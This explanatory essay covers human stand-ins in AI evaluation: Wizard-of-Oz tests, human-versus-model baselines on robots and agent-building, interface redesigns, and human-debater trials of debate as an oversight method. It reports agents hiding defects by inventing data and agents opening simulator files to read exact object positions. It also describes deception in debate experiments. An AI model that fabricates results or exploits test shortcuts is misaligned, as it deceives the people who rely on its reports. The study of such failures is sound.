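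A machine can be faster and cheaper than a person even when its work is less accurate. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on tasks such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents' work was worse, and they often hid its defects by making up data, but they finished 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. If someone needs a rough figure before a phone call ends, an excellent one tomorrow is no use, so testing the interface with a human analyst in the agent's place would undervalue it. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, warned that there is little point in an unrestricted simulation if the future system will have to work through a large database, because people can't do that work in a realistic time.

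Price is trickier because participants in a hidden test don't usually pay the wizard. It matters when the test charges them what a human would charge, or when the wizard has time only for requests that seem worth a person's effort. Few people would ask a bookkeeper to check every coffee receipt for reclaimable tax, but they might ask a program that does it for a fraction of a cent.

The expert may also be asleep when the employee lands at midnight, or have to check 300 hotel offers one at a time while software checks them all at once. A program that has stored every claim the company has filed could also detect that two colleagues have claimed the same dinner, which a bookkeeper looking at one claim would miss.

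Researchers can give the human expert some of the agent's advantages. Bookkeepers working in shifts can cover the night, and a search tool can make up for part of the agent's memory. If an advantage is the whole point of the product and researchers can't supply it, a failed trial with an expert is only weak evidence against the idea. Speed and scale hardly matter for an ordinary expense claim that can wait until morning. If staff reject the chat window even when the bookkeeper behind it knows everything the agent would know, the manager has fairly good grounds for giving up on it.

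Even then, better AI might make a different interface possible. An agent that can reliably reconstruct a trip from the employee's calendar, messages and card payments doesn't need a chat, so the chat's failure is not evidence against that agent.

### Does an expert's success show that a machine can match it?

A large concept value shows that the service would be worth having if someone could build it, but the capability gap could still be any size. In the invented example, the bookkeeper saves the employee 50 minutes by working alone, and that figure would be the same even if the model got every claim wrong.

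Nate was a shopping app that let people buy from online shops without going through the checkout, supposedly using AI. In a US criminal case against its founder, the Justice Department alleges that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly completed the purchases. According to Fortune (2025), the indictment alleges that the technology, which the founder had bought from another company, never reached the point of completing purchases consistently. If the allegations are right, customers who were happy with the app had been judging the contractors' work, and successful orders showed demand for the service but not whether the AI worked.

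Facebook was open about the people behind M, an assistant it launched inside Messenger in 2015. M combined software with human staff who stepped in when the software got stuck. Fortune (2015) said this could work for a small test but not for Messenger's 700 million users, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant* warned that the cost of the staff could rise sharply as more people joined. Facebook planned to train the software on what users asked for and what the staff did. ITPro's *Facebook bins M, its AI-powered virtual assistant* reports that M was popular with its roughly 2,000 users in California, and that Facebook announced its closure after about two years. Facebook may have had many reasons to close M, but the popularity of the staffed service wasn't enough for Facebook to extend it to the rest of Messenger's users.

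Finding out whether a machine can match the expert requires testing a machine. If a usable model exists, running it through the same interface directly measures the gap between it and the expert. If none exists, the expert's success is a reason to try building one, and a stronger reason when rules limit what the expert may know.

### Why the order of substitution matters

Suppose the manager switches from the present model with approvals, at 28 minutes a claim, to a model that is as good as the bookkeeper and acts alone, at 10 minutes a claim. The head of finance asks how much of the 18-minute saving came from the better performer and how much from the autonomy.

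If the manager counts the better performer first, the performer cuts the time from 28 minutes to 21, saving 7 minutes, and autonomy then cuts it to 10, saving 11. If the manager counts autonomy first, it raises the time from 28 minutes to 45, adding 17 minutes, and the better performer then cuts it to 10, saving 35. Both calculations are correct, and both give a total saving of 18 minutes.

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, explains the problem with a cup of instant coffee. Whether the pleasure of drinking it comes from the water or the powder depends on which went into the cup second, because neither is any good alone. Economists meet the same difficulty when they split a wage gap between groups into its causes. Naszodi recommends reporting the joint effect as a separate item. For two factors x and y that change from 0 to 1, it is

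f(x1, y1) − f(x1, y0) − f(x0, y1) + f(x0, y0).

For the expense claim, the joint effect is 28 minutes, which is also the difference in the value of autonomy between bookkeeper and model. If it were zero, the order wouldn't matter. Naszodi's data are on how often Romanian couples had the same level of education. Between 1977 and 2011, changing preferences had a substantial negative effect on this when the joint effect was counted separately, but almost none when it was counted as part of the effect of preferences.

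Another remedy is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) recommends such methods to banks for explaining why a forecast has changed, since the shares still add up to the whole and no longer depend on an arbitrary order.

| Minutes saved | Better performer | Autonomy | Joint effect | Total |
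|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performer first | 7 | 11 | | 18 |
| Autonomy first | 35 | −17 | | 18 |
| Average of both orders | 21 | −3 | | 18 |
| Joint effect kept separate | 7 | −17 | 28 | 18 |

The average shares out credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to a decision. A value of −3 for autonomy makes the approval step look almost irrelevant, even though dropping it saves 11 minutes with one performer and adds 17 with the other. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), a study of an agent that writes database queries, makes a similar point about removing an agent's tools. Large effects with opposite signs can add up to a small total, and the study reports each effect separately. A manager deciding about approvals today needs the −17, because it is the result for the present model, which is the one that would act alone.

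The concept value avoids this ambiguity only because its definition fixes the order, with the expert going in first. Measuring what a new interface adds with the model behind it could give a quite different number.

Interactions of this kind seem to be common, at least between a model and its scaffolding, often called a harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a small test on long coding tasks with three harnesses. Changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness, and changing the harness reversed which of two models did better in six of nine comparisons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *When Agents Fail*, with 52,168 recorded attempts across six benchmarks. The ranking of the harnesses varied with the model and the task, although OpenCode did best on average. *Finding the Right Fit*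 (2026) reached much the same conclusion from 66 configurations.

These studies concern the interface between model and tools, and the one between user and agent might behave differently. Still, they give a reason to be careful about assuming that a result for one performer holds for another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) counts the variation between repeated runs separately, because the same model in the same harness can score differently from one run to the next. In a trial with a dozen employees, random variation could easily be mistaken for an interaction.

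### Replacing one part with an ideal one

A stand-in can replace just part of an agent. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people to find out which part of an image-captioning system most needed work. One part listed the objects and actions it detected in a photograph, a second wrote 500 possible captions from that list without seeing the photograph, and a third picked the best caption. Online workers corrected one part's output, the team fed the corrected version back into the system, and the rest of the system ran as usual. Other workers then judged the final captions.

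Without any help, the system captioned 1,000 images, and 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory. Correcting only the detected words raised this to 68.0%, correcting only the written captions raised it to 59.3%, and correcting only the final choice raised it to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, so the experiment might have saved them months of work on the wrong part. Its most expensive version cost $1,850.

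The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and the joint gain was 29.1, so on average the parts interacted only a little. On single images, however, fixing one part could make the caption worse. In a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that error, the captioning component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. In a study by Mottaghi and colleagues, human labellers were less accurate than the software they replaced, yet the full system improved with them in it, apparently because the other parts could correct the kind of mistakes they made.

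A part may still matter even if replacing it with an ideal version brings no improvement. In Alzahrani's investment agent, one component guesses the state of the market and a second uses that guess to generate possible future returns. Giving the second component the true state made no detectable difference. But the second component was losing most of the information, reproducing only 29% of the real difference in average returns between boom and crisis, so a perfect guess could not have helped much. Similarly, a bookkeeper who read every receipt perfectly would seem useless if the program that filled in the form recorded every meal as entertainment. Alzahrani records a lack of improvement in such cases as "unresolved".

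Testing combinations avoids this problem, but three parts make eight combinations, and each may need its own participants. The tests cost much less when a stronger model stands in for a weaker one. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) swapped the models in an agent's modules this way and used Shapley values to divide the credit among the modules. On algebra problems, success rose from 21.6% with a small model in every module to 78.0% with a stronger model in three of them.

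A robot experiment shows that ideal parts can be hard to interpret when some combinations are missing. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 18 people share household jobs with a robot, such as assembling a toy car or packing a gift. For each step, the system decided whether the robot should do it or ask the person to. Each participant worked once with the team's own system, MICoBot, and once with a simpler one in which a language model made the decision. The team then used the recorded trials to calculate how two idealised versions would have done.

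| Version | Who does each step | Robot's skills | Person | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system | Language model decides | Real | Real | 27.8% |
| Ideal skills (calculated) | Language model decides | Ideal | Always helps | 33.3% |
| Ideal allocation (calculated) | Robot takes every step it ever succeeds at | Real | Always helps | 44% |
| MICoBot | MICoBot decides | Real | Real | 77.8% |

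Ideal skills add about 5 points to the simple system's average and ideal allocation adds about 16, but this doesn't show that allocation matters three times as much. Both calculated versions also assume a person who never refuses, so neither gain can be attributed to skills or allocation alone. Results also vary widely between jobs. Ideal allocation scored 41% against the simple system's 83% at opening a package and pouring it into a bowl, but 80% against 0% at packing the gift.

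The team did not calculate a version with both ideal skills and ideal allocation. By the definitions, it should succeed nearly every time, since the robot would complete every step it is capable of and a willing, competent person would do the rest. If so, ideal skills add about 5 points when introduced first and about 56 when introduced after ideal allocation. Better skills help little when the robot keeps taking on steps it can't do at all, which was the simple system's main fault.

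MICoBot beat the "ideal" allocation by more than 30 points because that allocation gave the robot every step it had ever managed, including those it usually failed. MICoBot considered the robot's chances of success and asked for help when they were poor. In Alzahrani's study, one repaired version of the investment agent likewise beat the reference policy meant to show how much improvement was available.

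MICoBot's success also took more of people's time, an average of 94 seconds per job compared with 23 for the simple system. Counting completed jobs leaves out this extra time, whereas U would include it. Most participants evidently thought the extra effort was worthwhile, since 78% preferred MICoBot.

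## What happens when people and models use the same tools?

In a matched-tools baseline, people do an agent's tasks through the same tools and with the same information as the agent. If they succeed where the agent fails, the tools were good enough, at least for a person. In a 2025 experiment, people steered a small robot through office errands and succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 40% for the best language model. By late 2026, one model had nearly equaled people in one matched-tools comparison, and another had outperformed them in a second. Researchers have also kept the same model and improved its tools, which in one experiment raised the model's score from 7% to 65%. A model that does much worse than people may therefore need only better tools, and a comparison on a single set of tools can't show whether that is the case.

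Here, "interface" means the interface between an agent and its tools, such as a robot's controls or a web page, not the chat window where a user assigns work.

### Passing the butter

Robots from companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind divide the work between two AI models. A language model plans and interacts with people, and a second model controls the joints and grippers. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests only the planning, so it uses a robot too simple to need the second model. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms.

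At each step, the language model looked at the latest pictures and picked one tool. The tools let it drive a set distance, turn by a set angle, wait, leave or return to its charging dock, and check the battery. It could also take a photo, look at a map with a grid drawn over it, and ask to go to a point on the map. Other tools let it read and send messages, and save pictures, in the workplace chat app Slack. While the robot was moving, the system took an extra photo every second.

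Six models made five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people then steered the robot from a web page that gave them the same tools as the models. The people did not know the tasks or the layout of the place beforehand. In the last task, people and models could ask up to ten clarifying questions.

| Task | What counted as success | Average of six models | Best model on this task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
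| Search | Drive to the exit and move close to the delivered packages | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Infer | Report that the butter is probably in the paper bag with a keep-cold label | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice an absence | See that the user has left the desk marked on the map, then ask or keep looking | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait for pick-up | Stay until the user has taken the butter, or promise to | 10% | 20% | 67% |
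| Plan a route | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most 4 metres | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Pass the butter | Collect butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 27% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 (37%), GPT-5 (30%), Gemini ER 1.5 (27%), Grok 4 (23%) and Llama 4 Maverick (7%). Google had trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically for robots, but that training evidently didn't help much here.

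None of the models noticed in any of their 30 attempts that the user had gone. In the pick-up task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and set off for its dock six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected the paper bag but turned too far while trying to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. The scoring counts this as a failure, although checking before answering is usually a good habit. When planning a route, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, through the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 still got there in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because its failed moves happened to let the robot drift around the corner.

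Some failures had little to do with skill. Gemini ER 1.5 lost three attempts at the full task by asking too many questions, despite instructions to ask only when necessary. When told to pass the butter, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* and replied with a line from it instead of doing the job.

The people saw the same photos and map and had the same controls, so a poor camera or a missing tool can't explain most of these failures. The set-up may, however, account for some of the models' trouble with waiting for the pick-up. Sharrock and colleagues suspect that the messaging on that task was awkward even for humans, whose success rate they give as 67% in their results and 50% in their list of limitations.

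Three operators are enough to show that the tools were sufficient, since that takes only one person whose success wasn't luck, but they are too few to measure the gap between people and models. If people could do a task only half the time, all three operators would still succeed in one experiment out of eight. The finding about the absent user still holds, because three successes out of three against none out of 30 is a very large difference.

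Counting only successful attempts, the models were faster than the people on every task. Sharrock and colleagues expected this because they had designed the interface for language models. Typing a distance and an angle is a clumsy way for a person to drive, and the same people would probably have been much quicker with a joystick. Because identical tools can suit one performer better than another, and the models' times leave out the attempts in which they got lost, the timings don't show who would be faster at office errands.

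The scores describe models from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's Astra 6 control a mobile robot with an arm. It succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at five household jobs, such as folding a towel or putting a toy lion away in a drawer. Another job was to pull a lamp's chain, which sometimes required finding the lamp first. The one failure came when the model grabbed the lamp's stem instead of the chain. The robot and jobs differed from those behind the scores, and no job involved waiting for someone or noticing that they had left, so the result is better evidence of progress in finding and handling things than in dealing with people.

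### People with an AI assistant

Steering a robot to the kitchen takes minutes. To compare people and models on longer work, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to build the same business agents as their seven models. Two people attempted each of seven tasks, and neither had helped write it. They had the same simulated customer, systems and tests as the models, but a soft limit of four hours, while the models had a limit of three. The people could also use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8.

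The table sets their scores beside those of Claude Opus 4.8 working without a person, averaged over three successful builds.

| The agent's job | Two people, each with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Checking supplier invoices | 99%, 99% | 72% |
| Turning customer calls into records | 45%, 74% | 64% |
| Finding policy violations in documents | 43%, 66% | 35% |
| Making slides | 43%, 64% | 70% |
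| Airline customer service | 56%, 68% | 61% |
| Answering questions about sales data | 51%, 70% | 65% |
| Bank customer service | 9%, 21% | 9% |

The people averaged 58% across the seven jobs, and the model averaged 54%. The better of the two people beat the model on every job except slides, but the weaker one often scored below it. The model's invoice score averages builds that differed widely, so at least one probably went badly wrong.

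Because people had the assistant, these figures show roughly what a person adds to Claude Opus 4.8, not how well a person can build an agent alone. That may be more useful to a company whose programmers already use the model. The comparison is also less exact because the people's assistant ran in Claude Code, while the model worked in scaffolding written by the research team, and because the model's averages leave out unsuccessful builds.

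People were better than the models at finding out what the customer wanted. The simulated customer gave only a broad description at first and revealed details when asked. People drew out 83% of the requirements on average, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65% for the newer Claude Opus 5, the best model. People typically went back with questions more than 20 times, whereas the agent tended to ask its questions first and then build. On each of the three jobs where the two people drew out different amounts, the one who learned more also built the better agent. For bank customer service, one person drew out 92% of the requirements and scored 21%, while the other drew out 46% and scored 9%.

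Both people who built the document checker drew out every requirement, yet they scored only 43% and 66%. Srivastava and colleagues separately used an AI judge to check whether the official answers for this job followed from the written policy, and only 28 of 50 did. Some of the mismatches may be the judge's mistakes, but even a perfect builder would probably have lost marks.

A low human score does not always mean that a task is faulty or nearly impossible. On bank customer service, the best person scored 21%, while Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 24%, even when only the worst of three builds counted for each test item.

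### Experts and models directing the same coder

Building an agent takes programming skill as well as judgement. The assistant did much of the programming for the people, but not necessarily in the same way as for the model working alone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had neither people nor models do the programming, because they wanted to measure experimental research taste, meaning how well someone with a fixed research problem chooses experiments and draws conclusions from the results.

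The person or model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. An AI monitor sends the description back if it dictates code or is too vague to carry out without guessing. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the results without suggesting what to do next. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is human. The Researcher reads the report and plans another experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

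Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published another that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher must choose 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is to train a small language model on them that predicts good-quality text in all nine languages as well as possible. A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share without any filtering, so that later ideas can be compared with the result.

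The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Most of the 20 models made six attempts at every task.

The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2, because it needed half as much experimenting. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The Claude Opus 5.5 figure covers seven tasks because the model refused one, and Jaffe and Sherburn calculated it by comparing the model with Claude Opus 5.0 and then converting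 the result into human terms. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary.

Claude Opus 5.5 led mostly by reaching a good answer sooner. Its lead in the quality of the final result was much smaller. It finished 14% above the expert baseline, on a scale where a naive solution scores zero.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because it sets their typical attempt against the best human one. But the arrangement may have been harder for people to use than for models. The monitor rejected 5.6 proposals per human attempt and only 0.5 per attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. Three quarters of the rejected human proposals were too vague. The rejection rate fell by 69% over the course of an attempt, so the experts were apparently learning how to brief an AI programmer. Each rejection took some of the expert's time but no chip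 time.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models did worse when they handed over the programming. Claude Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, which is not a detectable difference. They did not run the same check on people. A researcher who is used to reading the code and watching the logs might lose more by giving them up. If so, part of the models' advantage would come from the division of labour rather than better judgement.

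The best experts in this study began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, yet its multiplier was 1.72. Models may do well without this check because every task provides a quick and reliable score. When the scoring was withheld on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and no expert attempted the tasks without scoring, so we don't know how people would have done.

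### The same models with better controls

All these comparisons give people and models the same tools. Hu and colleagues instead kept the model the same and changed the tools, comparing two interfaces for a simulated robot arm. Both interfaces used the same camera images and the same software for moving the arm.

With the plain interface, the model gives a position and an angle in numbers and the arm moves there immediately, so a mistake shows up only after the arm has missed. The richer interface draws a virtual gripper over the scene. The model can move and rotate it, view it from another side, and place a crosshair on an object to check a position. The real arm stays still until the model gives the command to move.

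Each model attempted each of six tasks ten times with every interface. The easier tasks included turning on a stove and opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. The hardest required the arm to balance two blocks side by side on a third, with a tolerance of about 8 millimetres.

| Model | Plain interface | Richer interface | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra 5.6 | 6.7% | 38.3% | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.7% | 65.0% | 58.3 |
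| Claude Fable 5 | 23.3% | 85.0% | 61.7 |
| Sol 5.6 | 25.0% | 73.3% | 48.3 |
| Astra 6 | 93.3% | 100.0% | 6.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 4 of 60 attempts with the plain interface, so anyone who had tested it only that way would have concluded that it couldn't control a robot arm. The interface also affects how models compare. Terra 5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 look equally poor with plain controls but are 27 points apart with richer ones.

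Astra 6 hardly needed the richer interface. A better model and a better interface seem to be partly substitutes here, although the table understates any help Astra 6 got, because it could not have gained more than 6.7 points. In the invented expense claim, by contrast, skipping the approval step was worthwhile only with the better performer. A company that expects much stronger models soon might reasonably skip an expensive redesign of an interface like this one, while a company that has to use a cheaper model might get most of the benefit from the redesign.

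Astra 6 also showed that the plain controls were sufficient for these tasks, as the human operators did for the butter robot. Until then, it was unclear from the other models' scores whether anyone could do the tasks that way. A human failure would not have shown that the controls were insufficient, because a person entering three-dimensional coordinates by hand might well fail at something Astra 6 does easily.

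Hu and colleagues say that a person can also operate the richer interface, but they report no human scores. They had to stop agents from opening the simulator's files because some tried to look up the objects' exact positions there. A human operator looking at the screen would have been much less likely to do this. Anyone adding a human baseline to such a test would have to block these shortcuts as well as match the tools, or the model would have better information than the person.

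### Web pages that agents can read

Ordinary web pages can hold agents back in a similar way. An agent often works from a list of buttons, fields and labels that software extracts from the page's code. Something that looks like a button to a person may be missing from the list. A menu's options may not exist in the code until someone opens the menu, and a message confirming an order may disappear before the agent checks for it. *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) describes Affora, a set of rules and ready-made parts that keep such things permanently in the code while letting designers choose how the page looks.

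Gao tested it with Luna and Terra, two small to mid-sized OpenAI models. Agents succeeded in 46 of 60 attempts on ordinary pages and in all 60 on redesigned ones. They also succeeded in all 60 when Gao left the pages unchanged and gave the agents a text file of instructions. Much of the trouble was evidently missing information, which either the page or a separate file could supply. Adding the labels that websites use for screen readers didn't help, as agents then succeeded in 45 attempts.

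Gao had built those pages, so they may have contained just the faults that Affora was designed to fix. Results on websites that other people had built were more mixed:

| Website and type of task | Ordinary pages | Redesigned pages |
|---|---|---|
| Administration template, label doesn't reveal what is behind it | 16 of 71 | 46 of 72 |
| Same template, target already visible | 82 of 88 | 81 of 90 |
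| Customer database, all tasks | 71 of 98 | 70 of 99 |
| Test shop, original rules | 9 of 117 | 9 of 117 |
| Test shop, with one more rule | 9 of 117 | 80 of 117 |

The redesign helped where something on the page had been hidden and made little difference elsewhere. The most striking case was the test shop, whose pages used a kind of hidden selection button that the original rules did not cover. Applying those rules changed nothing, and the agents' results looked just like those of models that were bad at shopping. After Gao added a rule for the button, the success rate rose from 8% to 68%.

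Gao did not test the strongest models, which may gain less, as Astra 6 did with the robot arm. Gao did not test people either, and a page that lists every option at once might be ideal for an agent but tiresome for an employee who also has to use it.

### Testing both performers on both interfaces

Neither design gives a manager enough information to choose between a better model and better tools. Suppose the expense agent fills in claims on the finance department's web pages, and the department has built a new version. Comparing the bookkeeper with the model on the old pages measures the gap between them, but not whether the new pages would close it. If only the model is tested on both versions, the manager learns how much it gains from the new pages but can't tell whether the old ones were bad for people too.

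The manager can get both answers by having the bookkeeper and the model each use both the old and new pages. The success rates below are invented.

| Bookkeeper, old → new | Model, old → new | Gap, old → new | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% → 95% | 60% → 92% | 35 → 3 | The old pages hid something that only the model needed spelled out |
| 95% → 95% | 60% → 62% | 35 → 33 | The model is weak at this job, and the new pages don't help |
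| 65% → 95% | 30% → 60% | 35 → 35 | The old pages were bad for everyone, and the model is also weak |
| 95% → 80% | 60% → 92% | 35 → −12 | The new pages suit the model but get in people's way |

On the old pages, the gap is 35 points in every row. A manager who had only that figure might wait for a better model, which would be a mistake in the first row because the new pages nearly close the gap at once. Tests of the model alone would not distinguish the first row from the last, since the model goes from 60% to 92% in both. The difference between those rows matters to the company if employees have to correct the agent's claims on the same pages. In the third row, the model and the bookkeeper both gain 30 points, so the old pages were not especially hard for the model.

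The extra information is the change in the gap, which equals the bookkeeper's gain minus the model's. None of the studies of robots, agent-building or research taste measured it. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it tested revised screen designs on both agents and people. The agents completed more tasks with the new designs, and the people had no observable trouble using them. Adding human operators would complete the robot-arm experiment, since five models have already used both interfaces.

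A change in the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself, because it combines the random error of four success rates rather than two. With 60 independent attempts in each of the four combinations and success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 25 points. That is small enough to detect the change in the first row of the table, but not a change of 10 points. With three operators making one attempt each, the margin of error would be too large for the result to be of much use.

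Model runs are usually much cheaper than expert ones, so a team could try many interfaces on the model first and bring in people only for the two or three that matter most. The team should then run the model again on new tasks, since an interface picked for its high score probably owes some of that score to luck. A researcher can clear a model's memory before it tries the new pages, but a bookkeeper who has already filed a claim on the old ones will remember the trip and where the receipts are. Each person should therefore do a given claim on only one version, so the team needs either more people or a second, equally difficult set of claims.

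## Can people stand in for AI when methods of supervising it are tested?

People can also take an AI's place in tests of how to supervise it. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which works badly once the raters can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers tried it with human debaters before models could argue well. In a 2023 experiment, human judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser. A few months later, with models arguing instead of people, the figures were 88% and 78%. The human experiments were a poorer guide to what happened when models also did the judging, or when developers trained models to win.

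### People in every role

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to paying a physicist based on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist would earn just as much from lazy, wrong answers that sounded right. Training a model on laypeople's ratings rewards such answers too.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second expert. Two AI systems take turns making short statements, a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. If someone asks where to go on holiday, for example, one system might suggest Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who hadn't thought of passports can still follow the exchange. The method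 assumes that lies are harder to tell than to refute, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

No model could hold such a debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell (2019) proposed using two human debaters instead in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They call this a variant of the Wizard-of-Oz technique without the secrecy. Only the debaters are stand-ins, because the judge would also be human in the eventual system. They mainly wanted to know whether people judge well enough. They suspected that debate would improve the verdicts of judges above some level of ability and amplify the biases of judges below it, but nobody knew whether people were above or below that level.

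A good test needs a question whose answer the researchers know and the judge doesn't, a plausible wrong answer, and some facts that the judge can check. The researchers also have to remove signs that give away a human liar but might not give away a machine. In an informal game Irving and Askell describe, two debaters look at a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, while the judge sees at most a pixel or two. The judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because a lying human debater struggles to invent details that quickly, though a model may not. Irving and Askell worried most about this kind of error, in which a method passes the test with people but fails with AI.

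### Physics puzzles

In late 2019, Barnes and colleagues ran human debates at OpenAI on short puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

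Free-form written debates didn't work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. The team therefore made each round focus on a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited the vagueness of very short statements by later claiming to have meant whatever suited them.

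The next rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent made earlier in the debate, which couldn't know how the argument had developed since. A liar who hadn't settled every detail in advance would then contradict the copy. Developers can copy a program at any time, but the team was testing with people and had to approximate the rule, for example by having two people play each side. The team was looking for ways to break the rules, so it produced a list of faults and repairs but no accuracy figure to compare with later results.

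### Arguing about a story the judge hasn't read

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories, and argue for either the right or the wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument came with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look at the passage and any help provided, and choose between the two answers. They were most accurate with the passage and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy.

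The people who wrote the arguments had not seen the opposing ones, so the team suspected that judges needed to read rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but changed much of the set-up. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. The judges couldn't see the story and learned about it only from the debaters. Debaters answered each other over several rounds and could show short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

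For comparison, the team used "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one adviser who has read the story. The team had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right after 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. They also needed fewer rounds in debates, 2.7 on average compared with 4 in consultancies.

With samples of this size, the real advantage could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 20 points. The team also introduced consultancy several months after the debates had begun, so the participants differed slightly. An adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time is also a deliberately harsh comparison. An ordinary assistant usually tries to be right, so a debate would have less to correct.

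The same study tested GPT-4 in both roles. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies, so debate appeared to bring no benefit. GPT-4 was worse than people at deceiving the judge, succeeding 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, compared with 40% for human advisers. Michael and colleagues concluded that as models got better at arguing, debate would become more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

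### Models take over the debating

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) soon tested this with newer models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model prompted to act as a judge chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, the same ten-point gap as with human debaters. When a model judged, more persuasive debaters raised its accuracy and more persuasive advisers lowered it, as the human experiment had suggested.

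When human debaters argued and the judge was misled, the most common problem was that the honest side had failed to use important evidence. In consultancies, it was that the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues also found that these two problems were the most common.

In this case, the human results were a better guide to the next generation of models than the results from GPT-4, the current model at the time. But GPT-4 had taken part in only about 80 sessions of each kind, too few to rule out a ten-point benefit. Khan and colleagues also used the same kind of stories and hid them from the judges, so the human results only had to carry over to a similar task.

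*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with members of the public as judges. The judges were at a disadvantage because they knew little about the subject, not because a story was hidden from them. About half began with a false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Michael and colleagues had listed judges with strong existing opinions as a case they hadn't tested.

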